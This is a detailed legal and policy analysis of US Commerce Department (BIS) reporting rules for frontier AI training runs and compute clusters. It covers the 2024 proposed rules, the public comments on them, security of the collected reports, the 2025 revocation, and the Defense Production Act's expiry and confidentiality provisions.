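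Even if 7.102 applied, it gave weaker protection than section 705(d). Exemption 3 of FOIA requires a statute, but 7.102 is a regulation, and IEEPA has no general secrecy clause that would qualify. The department would have relied mainly on Exemption 4 for training plans and other business information, and on Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, for details such as home addresses. Exemption 7 might have covered reports used in criminal investigations, and Exemption 1 any that were properly classified. The Trade Secrets Act would still have applied to most of the business information.

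A journalist would therefore have had little chance of obtaining a report. Other governments had a better chance, because the regulation expressly allows the department to share information with allies and partners, and with other American agencies, but only as far as national security requires. It also expressly allows the department to share information with congressional committees, without that limit.

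The French government might have objected that an American agency was collecting the training plans and security failures of a French company, perhaps one that worked for the French military. It could also have invoked the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, but this would apply only to details such as the names and email addresses in a report, not to the number of operations. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, but a reseller in China that refused to report could have lost its American supplier.

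### The comments

The department had received 21 comments on its initial request in 2021, before the AI reports were part of the plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had used many of them in the proposal. Some commenters wanted a broad definition of cloud providers, to catch as many hackers as possible, while others wanted to leave out companies that sold only finished software. Those who addressed foreign subsidiaries wanted them excluded, and the bureau agreed.

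Many commenters supported keeping customer records, but some doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get around them. This objection is strong against checking everyone who rents a cheap server, but weaker against the AI reports, since a false name does not hide an order for 100,000 chips. The customer could still use a front company or divide the work among several providers.

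Most commenters were concerned about the cost, and many asked for flexibility or a way to avoid the requirements by following good security practices. BIS responded by letting each provider design its own program and apply for an exemption. Other commenters opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would leave gaps. BIS estimated the total cost at between about $277,000 and $172 million a year, but lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

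Some commenters feared that the power to ban customers would drive business to foreign cloud companies. BIS said it had tried to minimize the costs, and the draft required the Secretary to consider whether a ban would put American providers at a serious disadvantage. This did not address the concern that the AI reports would also drive business away, since a foreign laboratory that wanted to keep its plans private could rent from a non-American provider if it could find one with enough chips.

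Commenters wanted the rules to be consistent with the GDPR and California's privacy law. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but did not say which exemptions. It dropped national identification numbers, which Executive Order 13984 had listed, from the required information because commenters had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

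Comments on the proposal were due by 29 April 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, submitted its comments that day, citing a Lawfare article on the department's "Stored Communications Act problem". The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, a court order, the customer's consent or another listed exception. A regulation cannot override a statute, so the department would have had to show that IEEPA itself authorized the reports or that they fell within an exception. Consent was probably the easiest exception to use, because cloud companies could have required customers to agree to the reports before renting them machines.

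## September 2024: the proposed rule for quarterly reports

On 9 September 2024, while its cloud proposal was still a draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a proposed rule under the DPA. It would have turned the January 2024 survey into a regular reporting requirement for American developers and cluster owners. BIS called that survey a "pilot survey" in its announcement, although answering it had been compulsory. The proposed rule, section 702.7 of 15 CFR (the quarterly rule), appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September.

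The quarterly rule would not have stopped anyone from training a model or building a cluster, but the law firm Dorsey (2024) pointed out that the reported information could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI work.

### Who would have reported, and what

The duties applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens, permanent residents, any other individual in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centers counted as companies. An organization formed under foreign law was not covered, even if it trained models in its own American datacenter. The 2023 order had referred to companies without mentioning their nationality.

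A covered person had to notify BIS of two kinds of "applicable activities":

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations; and
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking of over 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second.

According to the draft's introduction, notifications would cover the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The proposed regulatory text was clearer about plans than about past activity, but the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) also read it as covering both.

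The draft did not define when an idea became a plan. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, gave the example of a startup with an early internal project that it lacked the resources to carry out. The startup might not think to tell BIS about the project, while a more cautious company might report every idea. BIS could have avoided this ambiguity by choosing a definite event, such as signing a contract for chips.

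After a notification, BIS would send the company questions. These would have to cover training activities and how the company protected them, the ownership and security of model weights, and red-team results. BIS added a fourth topic to the three in the order: other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". It could also ask about anything else it considered relevant.

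None of the four topics covered computing clusters, although the order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cloud company that bought a large cluster but trained no models could have notified BIS and then received questions about models it did not have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, responded in its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) by proposing a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters.

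### A company's calendar

Notifications were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A company then had 30 calendar days to answer BIS's questions. If BIS told a company that a notification or answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could keep sending it back until it was complete. If BIS asked a company to clarify an answer, the company had seven days to do so but could ask for more time.

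Suppose that a company finishes a reportable training run on rented chips in March 2025 and has no plans for another. BIS takes a week to send its questions and later finds a gap in the answers. If the quarterly rule had been in force, the calendar would have looked like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company notifies BIS of the run |
| 22 April 2025 | BIS sends its questions |
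| 22 May 2025 | Answers are due (30 days) |
| 2 June 2025 | BIS reports that an answer is incomplete |
| 16 June 2025 | The correction is due (14 days) |
| 23 June 2025 | BIS asks for a clarification |
| 30 June 2025 | The clarification is due (7 days) |
| 15 July 2025 | First affirmation that there is nothing to report |
| 15 October 2025 | Second affirmation |
| 15 January 2026 | Third affirmation |
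| 15 April 2026 | Fourth affirmation |
| 15 July 2026 | Fifth affirmation |
| 15 October 2026 | Sixth affirmation |
| 15 January 2027 | Seventh and last affirmation |

Each affirmation is a short email. After seven in a row, the company can stop sending them until it has something to report. If it had decided in August 2026 to train another very large model that autumn, it would have had to notify BIS on 15 October, and the count of affirmations would have restarted.

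In this example, BIS has complete answers about three months after the run ends, but it could take much longer because the draft set no deadlines for the agency. Early warning therefore depended on companies reporting their plans.

The requirements for cluster owners were less clear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked whether a company had to report the same cluster again every quarter. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from a technology trade group, suggested that an owner with no new developments should only have to confirm that the cluster was still running. In its introduction to the rule, BIS had promised that companies with no changes since their last report could submit a simple notice. But the regulation itself provided only for affirmations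 that there were no applicable activities.

A more serious gap was that the draft regulation covered anyone "coming into possession" of a large cluster, whereas the order covered anyone who possessed one. A cloud company that already owned its cluster when the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS evidently did not intend this, because its introduction to the rule included companies that had already developed large clusters.

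### What changed from the order

BIS kept the order's main thresholds, 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, but changed several of the conditions attached to them.

The proposed rule raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and BIS gave no reason for the change. Nvidia's systems typically used links of 200 gigabits per second for its A100 chips and 400 for the newer H100s, so the new threshold roughly separated the two generations. The change would have exempted few owners, since a cluster would need at least 160,000 A100s to reach the computing threshold. BIS also left it unclear whether the speed applied to a single link or to all of a machine's connections together.

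The order counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". BIS dropped this condition, which Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted to keep for a proposed registry of chips. Two datacenters with 30,000 H100s each have a combined maximum of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Neither was large enough to report under the order, but the draft would have treated them as one reportable cluster if fast enough links connected them. This made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting up the hardware. However, the machines still had to be connected by "data center networking", and an owner might have argued that a cable between two cities didn't count.

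BIS also specified that owners should calculate a cluster's maximum speed "without sparsity". Some chips can work up to twice as fast by skipping numbers that are zero, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed. Excluding the higher speed removed one source of disagreement, but BIS did not specify whether to use 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, which affects the calculated speed more.

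BIS planned a separate survey for biological models, using the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Under the quarterly rule, a company that trained such a model would have had to report it only if the run also exceeded 10^26 operations. For the survey, BIS would have had to find the developers and send them questions, which is harder to do with small laboratories than with the few companies that can afford the largest runs. BIS's 2025 list of recent surveys does not include one on biological models.

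The separate survey would also have needed a better definition. The lower threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, and *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by Encode Justice (now Encode AI), showed why this was ambiguous. If biological data make up 60% of one model's training data and 40% of another's, but the second model has twice as much data in total, the second has trained on a third more biological data. Yet only the first meets the definition if "primarily" means more than half. Encode Justice suggested either a specific percentage or a limit on the total amount of biological data, and acknowledged that both had drawbacks.

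The most important change for developers was in what triggered a report. The order applied to companies working on potential dual-use foundation models, whereas the draft applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A company training a weather model above that threshold would have had to notify BIS even if nobody thought the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The extra work for such a company would probably have been small, because most of the follow-up questions concerned dual-use foundation models and the company could have replied that it had none.

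BIS may also have created a loophole by counting training runs instead of models. The order covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, however many stages the training took. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later another 4 × 10^25 to teach the model to reason. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would exceed it alone. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which could mean each stage or all of them together. CCIA complained that the definition was unclear and wanted a list of activities that did not count as training runs.

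Another trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), asked BIS to adopt a common method of counting operations. Without a common method, two developers could carry out identical runs and only one might report. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) recommended principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had agreed on after the January survey. CCIA recommended them too.

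### How much work, and how often

The DPA requires at least 30 days for public comment on a regulation. BIS allowed exactly 30, until 11 October 2024, and collected the comments in a public docket, BIS-2024-0047.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. It is also about 30 times as long as BIS expects an average industrial survey to take.

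All three trade groups thought the estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said a report would need contributions from lawyers and from the people who ran the hardware, trained the models, tested them and forecast customers' demand. It mistakenly called 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected for each company, since 5,000 hours divided among five companies would be 1,000 hours each.

In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, called the cost of reporting minimal compared with that of developing a large model. The arithmetic supports this, since 333 hours at $200 an hour cost about $67,000, while a run of 10^26 operations cost around $100 million. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, a company would need only about two full-time employees for the reports.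 The trade groups' argument about whose time the reports would take was stronger, because the people who understand a model's test results are often the ones running the tests.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for one report a year instead of four, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted one or two. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer BIS's questions, and argued that quarterly reports would leave BIS with too much to read. But each report would have covered only six months of plans, so with annual reports a company could have planned and carried out a training run in the second half of the year before its next report was due. MIRI considered quarterly reports about right and thought that reports less often than every six months would be insufficient.

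Even with quarterly reports, BIS could have learned of a run only after it ended. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s decides on 16 April to start a run of 10^26 operations. At 40% of full speed, the run finishes in mid-May. The next notification is due on 15 July, and if BIS sends its questions the same day, the answers are due on 14 August, three months after the run ended. MIRI warned that developers might deliberately start risky runs just after filing a report. It proposed that companies notify BIS of unexpected runs promptly, for example within one business week, and that BIS shorten the reporting interval if training runs became shorter. By November 2026 the largest known datacenter could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under two days, so BIS would soon have needed to shorten the interval.

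Other supporters wanted extra reports for different events. Chaudhry proposed that companies report unexpected dangerous abilities in a model within a week. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed that they report major improvements with imminent consequences for national defense within five days. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large run and in the two weeks before a public release. It cited a press report that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a model, and that the team had judged the model unsafe after its release. Encode Justice calculated that BIS might not have heard about such a case for two and a half months under the proposed rule's schedule.

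An urgent notice would have been useful mainly if BIS had someone ready to read it. The draft did not explain what BIS would do after learning of a dangerous ability, and section 705 gave BIS no power to delay a release. Notice of an unexpected training run would have been easier to act on, since officials could have asked about security before training ended. It would also have added little work to a scheme that otherwise required less frequent reports.

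### What BIS should ask

BIS did not publish the questions it intended to send. CCIA wanted a standard questionnaire, developed in an open consultation, so that companies would know in advance what to record. SIIA wanted fewer questions, limited to matters critical to national security, and more room to explain the answers.

SIIA's examples are among the few public clues to the January survey's contents. It discussed "the set of benchmarks" that the survey collected to measure models' general performance, and warned that companies could game such tests. It asked BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment and more on whether the right safeguards were in place. It also thought the questions should reflect the limited role of outside evaluators, who advised companies but were not usually in a position to decide whether a model was fit for release. These comments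 suggest that the survey asked about benchmarks, pauses and outside evaluators, none of which were in the 2023 order's list of reporting requirements.

SIIA was right that a yes-or-no question can mislead. A developer may leave a dangerous ability in a model but block it in the product that customers use, and an answer about the model alone would omit that safeguard. However, explanations are harder to compare and make it easier for a company to avoid the question. BIS could have asked for both a test score and an explanation.

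The draft was also vague about dangerous capabilities. BIS listed the order's four subjects for red-team tests, including biological weapons and self-replication, in its introduction but not in the regulation itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed adding them in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). The draft also required companies to describe measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests, a phrase BIS had taken from the order. The phrase is awkward because a higher score is worse when a test measures how well a model can help make a biological weapon, and METR suggested referring to improved safety instead.

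Several groups wanted much more information than BIS had proposed to collect. Chaudhry asked for the raw data from red-team tests, because an average can hide a single very dangerous answer, and for anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any conflicts of interest. MIRI asked for companies' forecasts of future abilities, new training methods and plans for shutting down a cluster in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French datacenter where cutting the power took three hours because there was no universal switch.

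Chaudhry and Palisade Research also proposed a confidential channel for employees who thought their company had misled BIS. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed one for outsiders as well in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Palisade also proposed quarterly interviews with staff chosen by BIS. These were the most practical proposals for checking whether the reports were complete.

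### Open models

The draft had no special provisions for models whose weights anyone can download. Mozilla asked what would happen to an American programmer who contributed to a large open-source project in their free time, if the project later exceeded the threshold. The programmer would not control the project, and might not know who had started it, where that person lived or what work was planned next. The concern was reasonable, because the draft covered individual citizens.

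But the duty applied to a person "conducting" a training run, which probably did not include someone who only contributed code. A run that expensive would almost certainly have had an identifiable organization behind it, and BIS could have settled the matter by stating that this organization had to report.

Mozilla's other objection was harder to resolve with a definition. BIS wanted to know how companies protected their model weights, but the publisher of an open model has already released them. It can still report how it protected the training process and what its tests found. Mozilla argued that openness could improve security because outside researchers can find and report flaws. It asked BIS to share what it learned about threats and vulnerabilities with open-source developers, who would otherwise get little benefit from a confidential scheme. BIS could have issued general warnings,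 but the secrecy rules would have made it difficult to share details from a company's report.

### Email and espionage

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. It proposed that companies email their notifications to a single BIS address, though a notification alone could reveal that a company was about to start one of the world's largest training runs. BIS would specify later how companies should submit their follow-up answers, so those could have gone by another route.

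SIIA criticized the practice of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email, because anyone who gets into the inbox can read both. It mentioned recent breaches of government data but did not name any. The Commerce Department had already had several:

- In 2006, hackers using servers in China attacked BIS's own network. The agency had to replace hundreds of computers and restrict its staff's internet access for weeks.
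- In December 2020, the department confirmed a breach at one of its bureaus. It was part of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.
- In 2023, hackers based in China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read email at the State and Commerce Departments. One of the accounts belonged to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo.

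All three happened before the first AI reports arrived, so none could have exposed those reports. The 2023 attack is the most relevant because it gave foreign hackers access to an email system of the kind BIS proposed to use. They got in through a flaw in the email provider's security, so strong passwords at the department would not have stopped them.

End-to-end encryption, which METR recommended, would have given better protection. BIS would have published a key for encrypting messages and kept secret the only key that could decrypt them. A hacker who broke into the mailbox in the same way as the 2023 attackers would have found unreadable text, provided that BIS stored the decryption key elsewhere. The hacker could still have seen which companies had written and when. Microsoft, which hosted the accounts attacked in 2023 and develops AI models itself, would also have been unable to read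 its competitors' reports.

Commenters proposed safeguards for most of the ways in which information could escape, though each had limits:

| Worry | Proposed safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intercepts an email or enters the mailbox | End-to-end encryption (METR) | BIS must unlock messages to read them |
| Email is unsuitable for detailed reports | A secure web portal (SIIA) or an encrypted file-sharing platform (Center for AI Policy) | A thief can use a stolen staff account |
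| An intruder copies the whole collection | An isolated system that restricts copying (SIIA) | Authorized staff can still leak information |
| Too many officials see the reports | Three levels of confidentiality (MIRI) and written rules on sharing (METR) | Other agencies may protect their copies less well |
| BIS collects more than it needs | Strict limits on the data requested (SIIA and CCIA) | Officials have less evidence for checking a company's claims |
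| A journalist obtains a report under FOIA | An explicit exemption (CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce) | A regulation cannot create an exemption, because Exemption 3 requires a statute |

SIIA suggested modeling the portal on one that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used for declarations about software security. But in January 2024 a hacker had broken into another CISA portal, where chemical plants filed their security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hacker had taken any data, and the data were encrypted.

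Collecting the reports centrally might not have made espionage much easier. A foreign intelligence service could already attack the developers directly, and their networks held far more than any report would, including the model weights. Some of the information was also fairly easy to find without hacking. Large datacenters are visible from the air, and outsiders have estimated the computing power of several.

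Keeping the reports together would have been dangerous because a spy who broke in once could have compared the defenses of every leading American developer and chosen the weakest. METR wanted BIS to ask each company which measures it had and had not adopted from five security levels drawn up by the research organization RAND. The answers would have shown officials, or anyone who stole them, which companies needed to improve.

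Some proposals for better oversight would have made the collection more dangerous. The raw test data that Chaudhry wanted could have included a model's instructions for making a weapon. MIRI wanted reports on new training methods and recent breakthroughs, but warned that such "algorithmic secrets" needed protection comparable to that of weapons designs. It proposed the highest level of confidentiality for these secrets, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. It proposed a middle level for test results, so that BIS could share them with agencies such as the AI Safety Institute. IAPS went further and suggested that BIS could become a clearing house, sorting urgent safety information and passing it to others who needed it.

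The risk of espionage was a good reason to limit what BIS stored, but a weak reason to abandon reporting. BIS needed to know that a large run was coming and who was responsible for it, and a short encrypted notice would have been enough. It did not need a permanent copy of every company's security plan. Section 705(a) of the DPA allows the government to inspect records on a company's premises, so officials could have read the most sensitive documents there and kept only their conclusions. This would have required more travel and expert staff than collecting forms by email, and other agencies would have had less to consult. The proposed rule set no date for deleting old reports, so BIS's collection would have grown every quarter.

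## January 2025: what the revocation ended and what it left in force

BIS had not finalized the quarterly rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked the 2023 order along with more than 70 other Biden administration orders and memoranda. The revocation ended the plan to keep collecting AI reports. It left section 705 and the survey regulation in force, and the answers BIS already held remained confidential.

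### The reasons for the revocation

Executive Order 14148 gave no reason for revoking the 2023 AI order, which appeared only in its list of revoked documents. Its opening criticized policies on diversity, immigration and climate. Trump also told the heads of the White House domestic and economic policy councils to review agencies' actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

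Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", gave the reasons three days later. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. Three White House advisers were to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify anything that hindered American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The White House is not known to have published a list of what the review found.

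An accompanying fact sheet said the 2023 order had placed unnecessarily burdensome requirements on companies. That description fits the reporting duties poorly, since BIS had estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry, and even the trade groups that disputed the figure mostly asked for fewer reports rather than an end to reporting. The complaint about ideological bias did not concern reported details such as cluster locations or the protection of model weights.

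In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration made the better argument that the 2023 order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On this view, the reports were objectionable mainly because of what officials might later do with them. Mehra shared this reasonable suspicion.

Several groups, including the Center for AI Policy and MIRI, had urged BIS three months before the revocation to keep or expand the reporting. Without a duty to report, each company decides what to tell officials and when. The timing supports the groups' case, because Grok-3, the first model known to have used more than 10^26 operations, came out four weeks after the revocation. Two leading developers already had testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, but such agreements cover only the companies that sign them.

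### The instruction to Commerce and the companies' duties

The revocation ended the Secretary of Commerce's obligation to require reports. It also ended the thresholds in section 4.2(b), since their only purpose was to determine who had to report.

It was less clear whether companies that had received the January 2024 survey still had to report. Their duty came from BIS's demand under section 705, not directly from the 2023 order. If the survey asked for later updates, revoking the order would not by itself have cancelled that request, and BIS would have had to withdraw it. The questionnaire is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for updates. No company is known to have filed a second report.

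A company that had deliberately withheld an answer in 2024 remained liable after the revocation. Section 706(b) of the DPA provides that ending a rule, an order or even part of the act does not bar prosecution for an earlier offense. Under the general five-year limit on federal prosecutions, the government could bring such a case until early 2029. The Trump administration seems very unlikely to do so, since it regarded the survey as a burden.

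Section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying a DPA demand, also still applied. If a developer had given BIS details it had promised a chip supplier it would keep secret, the supplier could not cite the revocation as grounds to sue for damages.

### The two unfinished proposals

The quarterly rule was only a proposal, so the revocation did not release any company from it. On 20 January Trump also froze new regulations until his administration had reviewed them, so BIS would have had to stop work on the rule even if the 2023 order had stayed in force. BIS had 101 days to finish the rule between the end of the comment period on 11 October 2024 and the freeze.

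The cloud proposal was based on two presidential orders, and the revocation ended only one of them. Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 stayed in force, so Commerce still had an instruction to write rules on identity checks. The AI reports came from the revoked 2023 order, which had also delegated the IEEPA powers to require them. To require those reports after the revocation, Commerce would have needed a new delegation from the president or a persuasive argument that the 2021 order already covered them.

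BIS is not known to have published a formal withdrawal of either proposal in the Federal Register. The quarterly rule has the number 0694-AJ55 in the Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules that the government publishes about twice a year. Neither listing a proposal there nor dropping it changes the law.

Withdrawal would matter only if BIS wanted to finish the work later. An agency can sometimes finalize an old proposal. Under section 709 of the DPA, the final regulation would have to include written responses to the public comments. But the comments from 2024 would be a poor basis for a rule in late 2026, because the largest datacenters have become much faster since then. A new proposal would be safer in court and would probably produce a better rule.

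### The answers BIS already held

BIS obtained the survey answers under section 705, so section 705(d) still protected them after the president revoked the order that had prompted the survey. The clause applies whether or not the government still wants the information or has a current program for using it.

The regulation that deems all survey answers confidential, 15 CFR 702.3, also remained in force. The revocation shows why a company might make its own request for confidential treatment even though the regulation already covers its answers. If a later administration amended the regulation and argued that old answers were no longer deemed confidential, the administration still could not withdraw the company's request.

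The government could still release the answers under the clause's national defense exception, but neither of Trump's orders contained the necessary finding. Wanting to show that the Biden scheme had been burdensome or had collected little of value would not be enough to justify that finding. Section 705(d) does not require the government to notify the company before a release.

Even with the finding, the Trade Secrets Act would bar officials from disclosing the information without legal authorization. BIS could argue that the exception in section 705(d) provides that authorization. A company could reply that the exception lifts only the ban in section 705(d), not the one in the Trade Secrets Act.

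BIS also could not simply destroy or return the answers. They are federal records, and the Federal Records Act allows an agency to dispose of records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to rescind actions taken under the 2023 order, but subject to existing law, including the Federal Records Act. It is not public how long BIS keeps survey answers or whether it still has these.

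If the answers count as permanently valuable, BIS will eventually transfer them to the National Archives. Legal restrictions on transferred records generally end once the records are 30 years old, unless the head of the Archives extends them for a particular collection. For the January 2024 survey, that would be 2054.

The answers will lose some of their other protection much sooner. To rely on Exemption 4 of FOIA, an agency generally has to foresee harm from releasing the record. The planned start date of a training run was a valuable secret in 2024, but a developer would struggle to explain how releasing it in 2030 could hurt anyone. A description of how the developer protects its model weights could stay sensitive for longer, if the same systems are still in use. The protection under section 705(d) does not weaken with age.

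### The act's own expiry

Eight months after the revocation, most of the DPA expired. Congress had last renewed the act for several years in 2018, and it let the deadline of 30 September 2025 pass during a dispute over possible reforms. Since then it has passed three short extensions:

| Law | Enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 | 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
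| Public Law 119-37 | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The act lapsed for about six weeks, from 1 October 2025 until Public Law 119-37 revived it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in 40 years, including this one and an earlier one from October 1990 to August 1991.

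The latest extension of the DPA is in a law that mainly keeps the government funded. Section 2004 of that law, as printed in the Congressional Record, changes only the DPA's expiry date. President Trump signed the law on 2 September 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The DPA was therefore in force on 5 December 2026, with six days left.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending bill, H.R. 7688, that would renew the Defense Production Act for a longer period, to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

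The bill would raise two maximum fines that applied to the AI reports from $10,000 to $100,000, one for refusing to provide information and the other for disclosing confidential information. Both amounts are small for a leading AI developer, though the higher one could ruin an official who leaked a report. The bill would also stop the president from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal data. This would hardly have affected the AI survey, which was about models, hardware and security.

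Under the bill, the president could prioritize government orders only in a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service does not describe a similar limit on the power to demand information, so BIS could apparently still survey an industry outside an emergency. The bill would also add public health preparedness to the act's definition of national defense. That would strengthen one of the weaker parts of the government's case for the 2024 survey, because BIS could more easily connect a model's biological test results to preparation for an epidemic. A new committee on emerging technology would study AI among other fields, but the bill would not bring back the AI reports.

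### Whether the information power outlasts the act

Section 717 ends most of the DPA on the expiry date, and section 705 is not among the four provisions it exempts. But section 705(a) lets the president demand information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If Congress does nothing, this power will either end on 11 December 2026 or continue until December 2028, depending on which section prevails.

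The argument that it ends immediately is straightforward. Section 717(a) terminates Title VII "except sections 707, 708, and 721", and section 705 is in Title VII. Congress has changed the expiry date many times and could have added section 705 to the exceptions. If the whole section terminates, so do its words about two more years.

However, those words would then never have any effect, because they apply only after the act has expired. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute useless. Congress also had no reason to include the information power in the list of exceptions, because the provisions listed there are permanent and the power would last only two more years. The better reading is therefore that the power continues, although no court is known to have ruled on the question.

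Even if the power continued, BIS could not necessarily start a new AI survey. Section 705(a) allows demands that are necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the act, and some administration remains after the act expires. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explained to contractors that existing contracts with priority ratings continued during the 2025 lapse, but that agencies could not issue new ones. The government might reasonably use the two extra years to check that companies had honored those contracts, or to investigate earlier violations.

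A new study of AI developers would be harder to justify. Section 705(a) expressly covers studies of industry, but a company could question the study's purpose if the government could no longer use the act to expand production or direct supplies. BIS could answer fairly well during a lapse of a few weeks, when everyone expected Congress to renew the act, but much less well after a year.

The start of the two-year period is also open to dispute. Some provisions of the DPA are permanent, including the one on foreign investment, so a lawyer could argue that the act never fully expires and that the information power therefore never ends. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would defeat the purpose of setting an expiry date.

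### What expiry would mean for secrecy

If section 705 continues for two years after the act expires, its secrecy clause, section 705(d), presumably continues too. But the two-year provision appears only in section 705(a), which contains the power to demand information. A literal reading could leave the government able to collect business secrets with no duty under the act to protect them, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

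If all of section 705 expires with the act, an official who disclosed a survey answer afterwards might not commit a crime under section 705(d). The same would have been true during the lapse in October 2025. An official who disclosed an answer before the act expired could still face prosecution because of section 706(b).

A company might also rely on section 717(c), under which the end of the act does not affect any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" that the government has entered into. BIS promised confidentiality when it collected the answers, and a company could call that promise a "commitment". The argument is not very strong, because the rest of the provision is about money, such as loans and payments, and BIS demanded the answers instead of negotiating for them.

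Courts have faced a similar problem in export law. The Export Administration Act expired in 1994 and again in 2001, and people used FOIA to request licensing information that Commerce had kept secret under the Act. In *Times Publishing Co. v. Department of Commerce* (2001) and *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), two federal appeals courts let Commerce keep withholding the information under Exemption 3.

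These rulings would help BIS, but they arose in different circumstances. When the export law expired, the president used IEEPA to keep its rules going, and Congress later extended the export law to cover the gap after 1994. IEEPA covers foreign transactions, so a president could not easily use it to continue a law on surveys of American industry. It is also doubtful that section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3 even while it is in force.

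If the DPA expired, the AI reports would not immediately become public. The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 have no expiry date and would still cover most of what the companies submitted. The main risk is to information that is sensitive but not clearly commercial, such as the results of testing AI models for biological weapons risks. To withhold that information, the government would need to have classified it already or be willing to do so.

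### What a president could restart without Congress

As long as the DPA is in force, the quickest way to bring back AI reports is another survey. The Commerce Department would not need a new executive order or regulation, because Part 702 lets BIS send compulsory surveys and Executive Order 13603 still delegates the power to do so. Executive Order 14179 sets a policy against burdens on AI companies, but a president can change that policy at any time.

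After the order was signed in 2023, BIS took 88 days to write the survey and send it. It now has the old questionnaire and a standing OMB approval for industrial surveys, so it could probably send a new survey within a few weeks. BIS would still have to establish that no adequate and authoritative data were available elsewhere in the government. That has become harder since 2024, because developers now disclose some of the same information under state laws and federal agreements.

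Regular reports would take longer. BIS would have to allow at least 30 days for comments and then answer them, so a new quarterly rule would probably take three or four months even if BIS worked quickly.

The DPA also has a faster procedure, which BIS did not use in 2024. An official can issue a temporary regulation before taking public comments if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make a comment period impracticable. The official must publish the reasons and give the public at least 30 days to comment before issuing any permanent version. A temporary rule could therefore require companies to report within days of publication.

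BIS would need a convincing emergency. The discovery that a new model could break into critical infrastructure might qualify, particularly if other developers were about to train similar models. A general concern about AI would not qualify, because the government has known about the largest training runs for years and let the earlier scheme lapse.

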